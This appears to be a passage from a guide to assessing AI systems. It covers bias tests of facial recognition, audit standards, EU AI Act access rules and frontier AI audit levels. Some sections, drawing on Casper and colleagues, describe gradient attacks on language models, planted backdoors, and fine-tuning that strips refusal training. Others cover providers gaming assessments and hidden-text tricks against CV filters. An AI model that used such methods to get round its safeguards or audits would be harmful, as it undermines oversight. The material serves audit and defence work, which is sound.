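| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

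At a threshold of 0.80, 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database would return a wrong person about 99 times, compared with four times for Black men and less than once for White people. The rate of wrong matches was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. The table groups results by the person in the search picture, but most of the people wrongly matched, who could become suspects by mistake, belong to the same group as that person.

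A threshold of 0.90 removes the false positives, but the hit rates still differ, at 97.9% for Asian people, 91.3% for White people and 86.9% for Black people. A provider could therefore report an accurate but flattering result, either that the software found almost everyone in every group when searching without a threshold, or that it produced no false positives in any group at a threshold of 0.90.

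The Home Office says the software's hit rate is over 99% at the setting police use, and acknowledges that "in a limited set of circumstances" it is more likely to include people from some groups by mistake. Its summary gives neither the threshold nor the error rates. Only the laboratory's full table shows that a hit rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where error rates differ widely between groups.

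The test has limits too. The real database is about 100 times as large, and pictures from crime scenes are often worse than those of the volunteers. The results also depend on the mix of people the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top wrong matches when each group accounted for the same number of searches, but 9% when NPL weighted the searches to match arrest figures. The laboratory concluded that this mix can affect the results more than the software's own bias. NPL also left human reviewers out of the test, so its figures do not measure how many wrong matches officers catch. An assessor could measure that by giving officers searches with known wrong matches.

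The result applies only to the tested version. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and has since reached version 5.9. The laboratory was right to test version 5.5 because the police used it, but a buyer of 5.9 would need a new test. After the findings, the Home Office procured a different algorithm, which it says can run at settings without significant differences between groups. The police reissued their user training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter.

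Procedures had not brought the problem to the regulator's attention. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the UK's data protection authority, wrote that her office had learned of the bias only the week before, which she called disappointing given its regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies. Measurement revealed the bias, but informing the regulator depended on procedure.

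### Standards for management systems

Some standards apply to the organisation that builds or uses AI rather than to a particular system. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Kim and colleagues class it with guidance that organisations mainly use internally, although outside bodies also certify organisations against it.

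EN 18286 is the European standard for quality management under the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026 and linked it to Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It therefore carries the presumption of conformity.

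The two standards overlap, and an annex to the 2025 draft of EN 18286 matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. They differ mainly in how they define quality. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation largely sets its own objectives for AI, whereas CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286 defines quality as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. The draft has clauses on data management, validation, changes to systems, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, and an annex on consulting people about their fundamental rights.

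For the ranking tool, an auditor could use EN 18286 to check that the provider has a procedure for validating each release and that its staff follow it. The auditor would not necessarily run the tool. The provider might follow its procedure exactly and still use test data that contain no career breaks. A certificate for either standard is therefore procedural evidence, even if the auditor saw test results during the audit.

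The *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4), from Germany's BSI, sets minimum requirements for the secure use of machine learning in cloud services. Auditors examine the provider's processes and controls from development to operation. BSI warns that an audit report alone does not mean that a service's robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, explainability or handling of bias is appropriate for a customer's application. Customers have to read the report and assess the risk themselves. BSI does not select the auditors or review their reports.

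AIC4's criteria for explainability show why the warning is necessary. The provider itself assesses whether its service needs to be explainable and takes suitable measures if it finds a need. A provider that assesses this for holiday photos could have a clean report that is of little use to a hospital that wants the same service for X-rays. AIC4 also considers bias only where it affects information security, so a clean report is not evidence that a cloud-based ranking tool treats women fairly. BSI regards it as an open question how far robustness can be audited at all.

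### Schemes that combine both kinds

AI Verify, launched by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in 2022, combines process checks with software for technical tests. It covers 11 principles, including transparency, data governance, accountability and human oversight. The original toolkit has technical tests for three of them: fairness, robustness and explainability. For the other eight, a company answers questions about its processes and points to supporting documents. Process checks suit accountability, which is largely a matter of who does what, but are less satisfactory for security because an attack on the system can reveal weaknesses that no questionnaire covers.

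AI Verify does not set an ethical standard that a system must meet. Companies can run the software themselves, so a customer may still receive a reported measurement. But a shared toolkit makes that measurement easier to check, because an assessor with access to the model and the data can rerun the test.

In Kim and colleagues' framework, independent assessors grade process and outcome separately for each topic, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The topics cover the system's life from its original justification to monitoring. Before grading, assessors interview people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities that the system affects, and collect data, code, models and documentation.

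One topic is whether the system fits into the organisation's existing work. The process grade depends on whether the team studied how people do the task today and got approval for any changes. The outcome grade depends on whether the finished system fits. A team could do all its preparation and still build something worse than the old way of working. It would then get the top process grade and the lowest outcome grade, and averaging the two would hide the poor outcome from a buyer who needs to know about it.

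However, an outcome grade is not necessarily measured evidence, because an assessor could judge from interviews alone whether a system fits into people's work. The framework also gives all topics equal weight, whatever the application, so an assessor would need something like the protection requirements analysis to decide which low grades matter most. The lowest overall grade means "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", which is useful because a provider that withholds its model can't get a better grade on the strength of its documents.

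The researchers tried the framework on a tool that tagged business documents for a private firm and one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people but collected no data on how well the models performed, so the trials mainly tested the framework's procedural half. That half proved useful because the interviews revealed a problem that an accuracy test would not have shown. The developers of the document tool had not adequately consulted its intended users, and one designer described it as something nobody had asked for.

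Six experts also reviewed the framework, mostly favourably, though one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party assessment. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory. Some of the funding came from a research centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services.

### The trade-off

The table compares the two kinds of evidence, with the reported measurement between them:

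| | Procedural evidence | Reported measurement | Measured evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for a few documents, considerable for interviews and site visits | Low for the assessor, because the provider has already paid for the test | Often high, especially if the assessor has to collect and label data |
| Access needed | Documents, records and staff | The test report, and ideally the test data and settings | The running system, or its logs and data |
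| Ease of gaming | Easy on paper, harder when staff have to demonstrate a process | Easy, by choosing a favourable dataset, metric or threshold | Harder, if the assessor chooses the inputs and keeps them secret |
| Life after an update | Lasts as long as staff follow the same process | Applies to the tested version | Applies to the tested version, but the assessor can often rerun the test |
| What it cannot show | What the system does with a given input | Whether the test took place as described, and which results the provider left out | How the system behaves outside the tested conditions, or how the provider will respond to faults |

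The costs depend partly on what test materials already exist. The National Physical Laboratory could reuse the pictures of 401 people from the test of another company's software, so it did not have to recruit and photograph people again. Similarly, an assessor who has prepared 1,000 pairs of CVs can reuse them to test the next version of the ranking tool, or a competitor's tool, as long as neither provider has seen them.

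Measured evidence is also open to manipulation if the provider supplies the system, because the provider could hand over a version with settings that no customer uses. The assessor can guard against this by buying access as an ordinary customer. Procedural evidence supports the measurement, because release records help establish which version the assessor tested.

Procedural and measured evidence sometimes conflict. If the ranking tool's provider has excellent procedures but the tool fails the paired-CV test, the tested version should fail the assessment. The assessor should then find out why the procedures missed the problem, since the same gap may have let other faults through. If the tool passes every test but the provider keeps no record of changes, the assessor can report the good results for that version. However, there would be little reason to trust those results after an update,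 so an employer who bought the tool would have to repeat the tests each time.

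## When written evidence is not enough

After reading a provider's file, an assessor has to decide which claims to accept and which to test through measurement. Written evidence is enough to accept a claim when the evidence would probably look different if the claim were false.

Suppose the ranking tool's provider claims that someone is in charge of complaints. It supplies a signed appointment letter and that person's replies to earlier complaints, which would be unlikely to exist if nobody had the job. The provider also claims that recruiters notice when the tool ranks a good applicant too low, and supplies training slides and attendance lists. It could have both even if the recruiters noticed nothing. To check the second claim, the assessor could place some strong applicants near the bottom of test lists and count how many the recruiters find.

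The general rule is that the odds that a claim is true, after reading the evidence, equal the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Suppose 70% of ranking tools treat first names neutrally. If 95% of neutral tools and 90% of the others come with a statement that they are free of bias, the statement raises the probability that a tool is neutral only from 70% to 71%. A dated table of results from 1,000 paired CVs that shows no bias is harder to produce for a biased tool. If 95% of neutral tools and 10% of the others come with such a table, it raises the probability from 70% to 96%. An assessor rarely knows such percentages, but can often tell that the file would look almost the same if the claim were false.

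### When to start measuring

An assessor can't tell from a missing test report whether the system is sound or faulty. The assessor should first ask for the report, since the provider may have forgotten to send it. If nobody ran the test, someone needs to run it now. Measurement is also needed when reports contradict each other and the provider can't explain why. For example, if one report gives a shortlisting ratio of 0.91 and another gives 0.78 for the same version and period, the assessor has no basis for choosing the better figure.

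Gaps can be hard to see in a tidy file. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) match the Act's requirements with process controls and tests, which they regard as complementary. Their example is software that detects cyberattacks on the networks inside Scania vehicles. Some entries in their table describe completed work, such as trials with synthetic attacks, while others describe what engineers should do, such as adding a fallback mode. The entry on performance calls for a detection rate but doesn't give one. This is reasonable in an illustration of an ongoing project, but an assessor who received a similar table as evidence would have to separate the results from the plans.

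Unsuitable test data are another reason to measure. A provider that tested its tool only on applications for office jobs would report the same accuracy whether or not the tool worked for nurses. A change to the system or its setting since the test is also a reason to measure, and the assessor should ask which results the change could affect. For example, a new CV parser could affect nearly all of them, but a new logo on the recruiter's screen affects none.

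High stakes don't alter what the file reveals, but they reduce the doubt an assessor can accept. In the example with the clean table, a 4% chance of bias remains. Suppose a test that would catch the bias costs €20,000. If undetected bias would cause €200,000 of harm, the expected loss without the test is €8,000, and the test is not worth its price. If the harm would be €2 million, the expected loss is €80,000, and it is. (Some harms, such as the loss of a career, are hard to express in euros, which is a reason to test more readily.)

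Some claims can't be verified from documents alone. For example, the provider of a CV-screening system may state that applicants can't raise their scores by hiding text in a CV, and describe the filter meant to prevent this. The description would be the same even if the filter missed white text on a white background, so someone has to test the filter by trying to get hidden text past it.

### An attempt to certify an emotion-recognition system

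In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) met several of these problems when they applied the Fraunhofer catalogue to RIOT, a public art installation that shows an interactive film. A webcam photographs the viewer's face, software predicts the viewer's emotion, and the plot changes accordingly. The software comes from EmoPy, an open-source project that no longer has an active development team.

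The researchers rated the protection requirement as medium for four of the catalogue's six dimensions and examined two of those, reliability and fairness. They worked from code repositories, articles, videos and descriptions of the training data. These materials did not show which trained model the installation used or which emotions the model had learned to recognise. The researchers therefore assumed that the model was EmoPy's standard network, trained on anger, fear, calm and surprise. The former lead developer answered questions, but some details had become unclear over the years.

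The file also lacked robustness tests, fairness metrics and a list of groups to compare. The researchers concluded that the system could meet the reliability criteria if its testing and documentation improved, but could not meet the fairness criteria without significant further work. In a workshop version, *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues* (2025), they explain that they calculated no fairness metrics because the fairness criteria were so unclear. The documents were enough to refuse a certificate, but not to find out whether the software worked worse for some people than for others.

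In a follow-up, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the same researchers rebuilt the model, tested it, improved it and assessed it again:

| | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Images behind that figure | Validation images from two datasets | Test images from an enlarged collection of three datasets |
| Confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
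| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not measured | 69.78% and 66.22% |

Confidence here is the probability that the model assigns to the emotion it chooses. With four emotions, it can't be lower than 25%. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The maximum entropy for four emotions is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the rebuilt original rated all four as almost equally likely. Nobody could have learned this from EmoPy's published results, which were mainly counts of how often the model confused one emotion with another.

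The rebuilt original was right about twice as often as its confidence implied, so Autischer and colleagues go somewhat too far in concluding that it was not dependable. A model can choose correctly while reporting low confidence. The training method may explain part of the gap, because it rewarded the four outputs for having the right proportions, whatever their size, and so did little to push them far apart. The improved model appears to be overconfident, by about ten percentage points if 78.7% is its average confidence on the test images. The calibration check that Buscemi and colleagues include among their tests would have examined this kind of mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

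The gain in accuracy is also uncertain, because the two models were tested on different images. The first model was an inexact reconstruction of EmoPy's, with about 1,700 trainable parameters, while the earlier paper lists 15,640 for the original network. The researchers treat the two as functionally equivalent, but the low confidence was measured only in the reconstruction.

The improved model met the minimum accuracy of 60%, but the researchers do not justify that threshold. They set no numerical limit for differences between groups. Accuracy was nearly 70% for faces labelled Caucasian, 67% for Asian and 62% for African-American. The researchers judged the largest gap, 7.85 percentage points, acceptable. Another program had estimated the group labels from the photographs, so its errors affect the comparison.

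For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was 45.61%. The researchers found no more training images for this group and noted that older people were not the installation's main audience. Accuracy on blurred images was 54.89%, which they accepted because the installation's operators can control blur. Both results would have failed if the 60% minimum had applied to each group and condition. These exceptions may be reasonable for an art installation, but the people who improved the model also judged it, and an independent assessor might not have granted the exceptions.

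### How auditors verify a provider's evidence

An assessor with an active provider has more options than the Austrian researchers had at first. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) adapt the procedures of financial auditors, who check a company's evidence rather than produce its accounts. Their example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. From the law and their own experience, they derive 14 main criteria, with eight on the analysis of differences between groups, three on governance, and three on the provider's risk assessment.

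The auditor first learns how the system works through a questionnaire or interviews. The provider then submits documents for each criterion. If these documents leave a question unanswered, the auditor can request more or can interview employees and outside parties. After forming a preliminary opinion, the auditor checks whether the evidence is true, for example by examining communication logs or watching someone repeat a calculation.

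Suppose the ranking tool's provider reports a shortlisting ratio of 0.91. The auditor asks for the numbers of women and men used to calculate it and interviews the analyst who prepared them. The analyst mentions leaving out applicants who withdrew, a step not described in the report. The auditor then watches the analyst run the calculation again, and the result is 0.91.

Getting 0.91 again when the calculation is repeated makes an invented figure or a copying error unlikely. But the result would be the same if someone had deleted unfavourable cases from the file beforehand. The auditor can make the demonstration more informative by choosing a month on the spot and comparing the number of applicants in the file with the employer's records. Repeating the calculation also can't show how the tool would treat applicants who were not in the data.

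To find that out, the auditor has to test the tool independently, for example with new paired CVs. Lam and colleagues call this direct assessment. They treat it as a separate approach that auditors can combine with verification, not as a compulsory last step. They prefer verification partly because auditors who run their own tests may find it hard to judge those tests impartially. However, a second auditor could review the tests, whereas nobody can recover a result that the provider never measured. They also acknowledge that direct assessment may offer better protection against rubber-stamping. (All of them work for a company that sells such audits.)

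### Access and testing under the EU AI Act

The AI Act also arranges evidence in a sequence and sets conditions for the more intrusive steps. Annex VII covers assessment by a notified body before a system goes on the market. The other provisions below apply to public authorities. Market surveillance authorities enforce the Act in each country, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

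| Provision | What it allows or requires | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Annex VII, point 4.3 | The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data | Access is relevant and limited to what the body needs for its tasks |
| Annex VII, point 4.4 | The notified body may require more evidence or further tests from the provider | These enable a proper assessment of conformity |
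| Annex VII, point 4.4 | The notified body must itself carry out adequate tests, as appropriate | It is not satisfied with the provider's tests |
| Annex VII, point 4.5 | The notified body gets access to the training and trained models, including relevant parameters | Access is necessary to assess conformity, all other reasonable means are exhausted and have proved insufficient, and the body gives reasons for its request |
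| Article 74(13) | A market surveillance authority gets access to a high-risk system's source code | Access is necessary to assess conformity, tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documents are exhausted or have proved insufficient, and the authority gives reasons for its request |
| Article 77(3) | A body that protects fundamental rights may ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of a high-risk system | The documentation is insufficient to establish whether someone has breached EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, and the body gives reasons for its request |
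| Article 92 | The AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model, and the Commission may request access to it, including its source code | The AI Office has consulted the European Artificial Intelligence Board, and either the information it requested is insufficient to assess compliance or it is investigating systemic risks at EU level |

The AI Office can use the second route under Article 92 only for models with systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. It does not have to find the documents insufficient first. Under Article 92, the Commission sets the detailed arrangements for evaluations, including the selection of independent experts, through implementing acts.

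A notified body that wants access to the trained model must have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. A market surveillance authority that wants source code must only have exhausted other checks or found them insufficient, so it doesn't have to complete a series of checks that clearly can't answer its question. Neither condition applies to ordinary tests that submit inputs and record outputs. Under point 4.4, a notified body can run these tests if it is dissatisfied with the provider's own.

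For the weld camera or the ranking tool, source code may also be less useful than expected. It can show which information enters the model, but the learned parameters determine how much each item counts. A gradient attack also requires those parameters, so a notified body that wants to run one should explain in its request why attacks based only on outputs can't answer the question.

RIOT's software falls under biometrics in Annex III. If a provider marketed it in the EU after the high-risk duties begin, a notified body would have to assess it unless the provider had applied suitable harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* lists emotion recognition among the systems that the testing company may assess. After seeing EmoPy's published results, an assessor could require the provider to run robustness and fairness tests,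 and would have to run its own if the provider's were unsatisfactory.

The European Union's amendments of July 2026 do not change the conditions in the table, but they change some of the procedures through which those conditions apply. Points 4.3 to 4.5 of Annex VII still apply to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, and the assessment must now also cover the provider's quality management system. The AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It has the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems, including access to source code. It can make a simple request, which the company may decline, or issue a binding decision backed by fines. Where these systems need an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for the assessment but delegates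 the work to notified bodies, and the provider pays.

Under the amendments, bodies that protect fundamental rights now request documents under the Act from the market surveillance authority, which must, where necessary, obtain them from the provider or deployer without undue delay. These bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

Suppose several women complain to an equality body about the ranking tool once the high-risk duties apply. The equality body asks the authority for the documentation and finds the ratio of 0.91 but no results for applicants with career breaks. It can then ask the authority for testing, explaining that the documents aren't enough to settle the complaint. The authority has to organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. Because the tool needs no assessment by a notified body, this could be its first test by anyone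 other than the provider or its customers.

### Documents first, tests last

Reading a tool's file before deciding whether to test it saves money. Suppose an auditor has 100 tools to assess, and reading a file takes two days while testing a tool takes 15. Reading every file and testing every tool would take 1,700 days. Reading every file but testing only the 20 tools whose files raise doubts would take 500. Lam and colleagues make a similar argument for organisations that use dozens or hundreds of algorithms.

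Documents can also improve the test. In an example from Lam and colleagues, a provider's risk assessment shows that recruiters are much more likely to contact applicants on the first page of results. The auditor then knows to check whether the bias analysis accounts for which page applicants appear on. An auditor who started with average scores for women and men could miss the problem.

Written evidence also lets the provider reveal less. A trained model may be its most valuable asset, and a leak could let a competitor copy it. Autischer and colleagues therefore see the Fraunhofer catalogue's reliance on documents as a possible advantage for proprietary systems, although they suggest adding technical checks in their workshop paper.

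A well-written file can delay the test that would expose a fault. A provider with a large compliance department can answer every question with another report, while a careless provider with a thin file may face a test in the first month. If a tool ranks 2,000 applicants a week and its provider takes four weeks to answer each of three successive requests, the tool will have ranked 24,000 people before the first test.

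Delay is less of a problem before a system goes on the market. A provider that needs a certificate can't sell until the notified body is satisfied, so it has a reason to cooperate. Once the system is in use, the provider keeps earning money during the investigation, and the delay harms the people affected. A strict requirement to exhaust the documents before using other methods is therefore easier to defend before a system is sold than after complaints about it.

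The usual arguments for putting tests last apply mainly to expensive tests and to those that need access to the model or source code. A small test through the recruiter's screen costs little and reveals nothing that a customer couldn't see. If 6% of paired CVs produced an excessive difference in scores, a sample of 50 pairs would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such pair. One such pair would not be enough to fail the tool, but it would justify a larger test while the assessor was still reading the written evidence. Finding none in so small a sample would not show that the tool was neutral.

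The assessor should begin by reviewing the documents and running inexpensive tests, and request the model or code only for questions that remain unresolved. The assessor and the provider should also agree at the start on a deadline for each request. After that date, the assessor should treat any document not received as unavailable and proceed with the test, even if the provider promises to send it.

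## What depth of assessment means

Two assessors may both report that they tested whether the weld camera finds cracks, although one spent an afternoon on it and the other three months. The difference between them is one of depth, which has five components:

| Component | Shallow assessment of the camera | Deep assessment of the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Only its decisions to accept or reject a weld | Also its scores, parameters and training images |
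| Coverage of conditions | One type of steel under day-shift lamps | All types of steel, both shifts, clean and dirty lenses |
| Amount of testing | 50 cracked welds | 2,000 cracked welds |
| Time | One afternoon | Three months |
| Independence | The provider's engineers choose the welds | An outside laboratory chooses them and keeps them secret |

Depth in one component does not make up for a lack of it in another. An assessor who tests the camera on all 2,000 cracked welds under day-shift lamps still knows little about how it works on the night shift. The amount of testing is also distinct from the time it covers. Testing 2,000 welds in one afternoon shows how the camera works that afternoon, while spreading the tests over three months could reveal that it misses more cracks as dust collects on the lens. An assessor who has the model's parameters for two days may find less than one who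 can only submit images but has months to follow up odd results. An assessment report should therefore describe each component, because "in-depth testing" could refer to any of them.

### Depth, breadth and strictness

Breadth is the number of properties that an assessment examines. Reading the provider's reports on six properties of the ranking tool is a broad but shallow assessment, while running thousands of paired CVs through the tool and examining nothing else is a narrow but deep one. When time is fixed, more breadth leaves less time for depth. An assessor with 30 days can spend five days on each of six properties or 15 days on each of two.

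Strictness is how high the threshold is. Suppose one assessor requires a ratio of at least 0.9 between women's and men's shortlisting rates, and accepts a provider's report that its tool achieves 0.91. Another assessor, examining a different tool, requires only 0.8 and calculates 0.84 from the employer's own records. The second verdict has better support despite the less strict threshold, because if the first provider left out unfavourable months, its tool's true ratio could be 0.75.

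A stricter threshold can provide a safety margin when the evidence is weak, but the assessor has to know roughly how wrong the evidence could be. For example, a margin of 0.1 is too small if a reported figure is off by 0.15.

### What each form of access allows

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main forms of access:

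| Access | What the assessor gets | What it can help find |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the assessor chooses | Wrong answers, gaps between groups, and failures that testers can provoke by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible answer | Near misses, and attacks guided by small changes in the probabilities |
| White-box | Parameters, internal activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Failures too unusual to find by trial and error, and abilities that safety training has hidden |
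| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, details of deployment and internal test results | Likely causes of faults, and gaps in the provider's own tests |

White-box access helps most with attacks, because it allows gradient attacks like those used on images. These are harder on text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, but researchers have found ways to approximate the gradients. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person trying prompts by hand would be very unlikely to find them. An assessor can also alter the model's internal activations, which may expose a planted backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) without the assessor guessing the trigger.

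Further training can reveal abilities that a language model doesn't normally show. Providers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid this. A black-box tester who sees only refusals can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or has been trained not to use it. The difference matters if the provider lets customers train the model further, or if someone steals the parameters.

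White-box access may also provide evidence that a fault is absent. One of the paper's examples is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An assessor could ask the same questions while posing as a conservative and then as a liberal, but could try only some of the possible conversations. With access to the activations, the assessor could train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier can't do better than chance, the model is less likely to adapt its answers to the user's politics. This evidence is incomplete, because a better classifier might succeed. Even if a classifier does succeed, the model may not use the information.

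Outside-the-box access helps an assessor choose which tests to run. If the assessor sees that the ranking tool's training data contain hardly anyone with a career break, they know to include career breaks in the paired CVs.

A blogger whose company audits algorithms rejected much of this argument within weeks, in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). The blogger argues that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong and leave the cause to whoever repairs it. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have an incentive to find faults that are easy to fix. The blogger also denies that black-box auditors have to guess at relevant inputs, saying they can use all the historical data on how a system treated real people.

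This is a good reply for the ranking tool. If a year of shortlists shows that women do worse than equally qualified men, the employer has reason to stop using the tool, whatever its parameters are. The reply is weaker for a new system, which has no history, and for attacks that nobody has tried yet. The dispute is also partly about terminology, because Casper and colleagues would probably count a provider's historical records as outside-the-box access.

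*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because this provides concrete evidence about the specific system and works for any type of model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues agree in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and add that the provider should allow many queries. For greater confidence, they expect auditors to need internal information and versions of the system without its safety filters, which show what could happen if the filters failed.

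### Graded schemes in other fields

Financial auditors, IT security laboratories and safety engineers had to describe depth of assessment long before AI assessors did. Their schemes use named grades, but the grades measure different things.

ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial statements, has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion, such as "The provider checked its shortlisting rates every month." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and states only that they found nothing to suggest that the provider failed to do so. Both levels can apply to the same statement and criteria.

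The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards, define seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). At EAL1, evaluators test the product's security functions against a basic description of them. At EAL4, they also examine the design and some of the source code, and at EAL7 the developer must supply a formal, mathematical description of parts of the design. At higher levels, evaluators test whether the product can resist more capable attackers. The level does not show how many security functions the product has, because a separate document lists the functions under evaluation. Evaluators may have tested a high-level card in depth but covered only a few functions.

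IEC 61508 is a general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. Its four safety integrity levels (SIL) limit how often a safety function may fail. For an emergency shutdown that operators rarely need, the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand must be below 1 in 10 at SIL 1 and below 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4. The standard also has tables that rate development and test techniques for each level. In the 2010 edition, tests that execute every statement in the program are recommended at SIL 1 and highly recommended from SIL 2. Tests that take every branch are highly recommended from SIL 3. Developers must justify omitting a highly recommended technique.

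| What rises with the grade | ISAE 3000 | Common Criteria | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | No fixed rule | From a basic description to source code and a formal design | No separate grades |
| Coverage | More of the subject matter | More of the design | More of the program code |
| Amount of testing | More evidence | More tests and stronger attacks | More techniques |
| Time | Longer in practice | Longer in practice | Longer in practice |
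| Independence | The same for both grades | The same at every level | From an independent person to an independent organisation |
| Strictness | Unchanged | Unchanged | The permitted failure rate falls |

IEC 61508 raises the depth of assessment and the strictness of the target together. This makes sense for a shutdown system, because a lower failure rate takes more evidence to establish. But a reader who knows only that a system "meets SIL 3" can't separate the strictness of the target from the depth of the assessment.

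An assessor can't simply apply these grades to AI. A neural network runs almost the same lines of code for every input, so a test with a single photograph of a weld may run all of them and meet the coverage target without showing whether the system finds cracks. The highest Common Criteria levels depend on a precise design from which engineers can derive the correct behaviour, and a learned model has no such design. ISAE 3000 transfers more easily because it grades the auditor's confidence in a statement, whatever the statement is about.

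### Four assurance levels for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues propose grades designed for companies that build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) combine several components of depth:

| Level | Duration | Access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; some internal information; written statements from the company | The auditor's own tests for dangerous capabilities, limited red teaming, interviews with key staff |
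| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs and data; safety documents; records of decisions and incidents | Repeats of some of the company's own tests, extensive red teaming, interviews across departments, checks that the tested models are the ones in use |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed records of computing use; authority to examine anything | Continuous automated monitoring, research into the models' inner workings, review of major decisions as they happen |
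| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; full access to the organisation for several audit teams; short-notice inspections | Checks of the hardware, unannounced inspections, separate verification by each team, rewards for whistleblowers |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. They might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This wording resembles the negative wording of limited assurance under ISAE 3000. At AAL-2, they can detect sloppy safety practices and selectively reported test results, but could miss a model that the company trained in secret. At AAL-3, they should detect most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to work even when a company or state is determined to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms control treaties.

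They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready in the first half of the year, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

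Higher levels also cover more, from one system up to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues have good reason to widen the scope, since an auditor could correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled and miss an internal tool with wider permissions and weaker safeguards. However, combining scope, access and duration in one number makes some audits hard to classify. If a company gave an auditor white-box access to one model for two weeks, the access would suit AAL-3 but the duration would suit AAL-1.

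The labels for access need checking too. AAL-1 includes "black-box" access to logits, the raw scores from which a language model's word probabilities are calculated, while Casper and colleagues count access to such probabilities as grey-box. An audit report should therefore list what the auditors could see. (Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain work if companies adopted it.)

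### The A5 draft

Germany's BSI is developing the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, or A5, a scheme that uses an audit method from accounting. According to usd's *A5* (2026), BSI published a draft in July 2026. The draft is for providers, operators and others who develop or oversee AI systems. Its first criteria form a baseline module that does not depend on the technology or the application, so the same criteria would apply to a chatbot and a weld camera.

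The method follows that of C5, BSI's catalogue of security criteria for cloud services, and is based on ISAE 3000. Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom (2026), also names the revised ISAE 3000, or its German counterpart IDW PS 860, as the basis for C5 attestations. A common audit basis should make reports easier to compare, and many auditors already know how to use it.

But the grade of assurance applies only to the statement the auditor examined. Reasonable assurance that a provider tests its ranking tool for bias every month is still only procedural evidence. A baseline module that covers every application can hardly specify how many paired CVs to test or how to photograph welds at night. Those details would have to come from further modules or from the auditor.

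BSI accepted comments on the A5 draft until 31 August 2026. As far as is publicly known in early December, it has not announced a final version or any resulting changes. For now, an assessor can use A5 as a source of criteria but should describe it as a draft.

### Should depth follow criticality?

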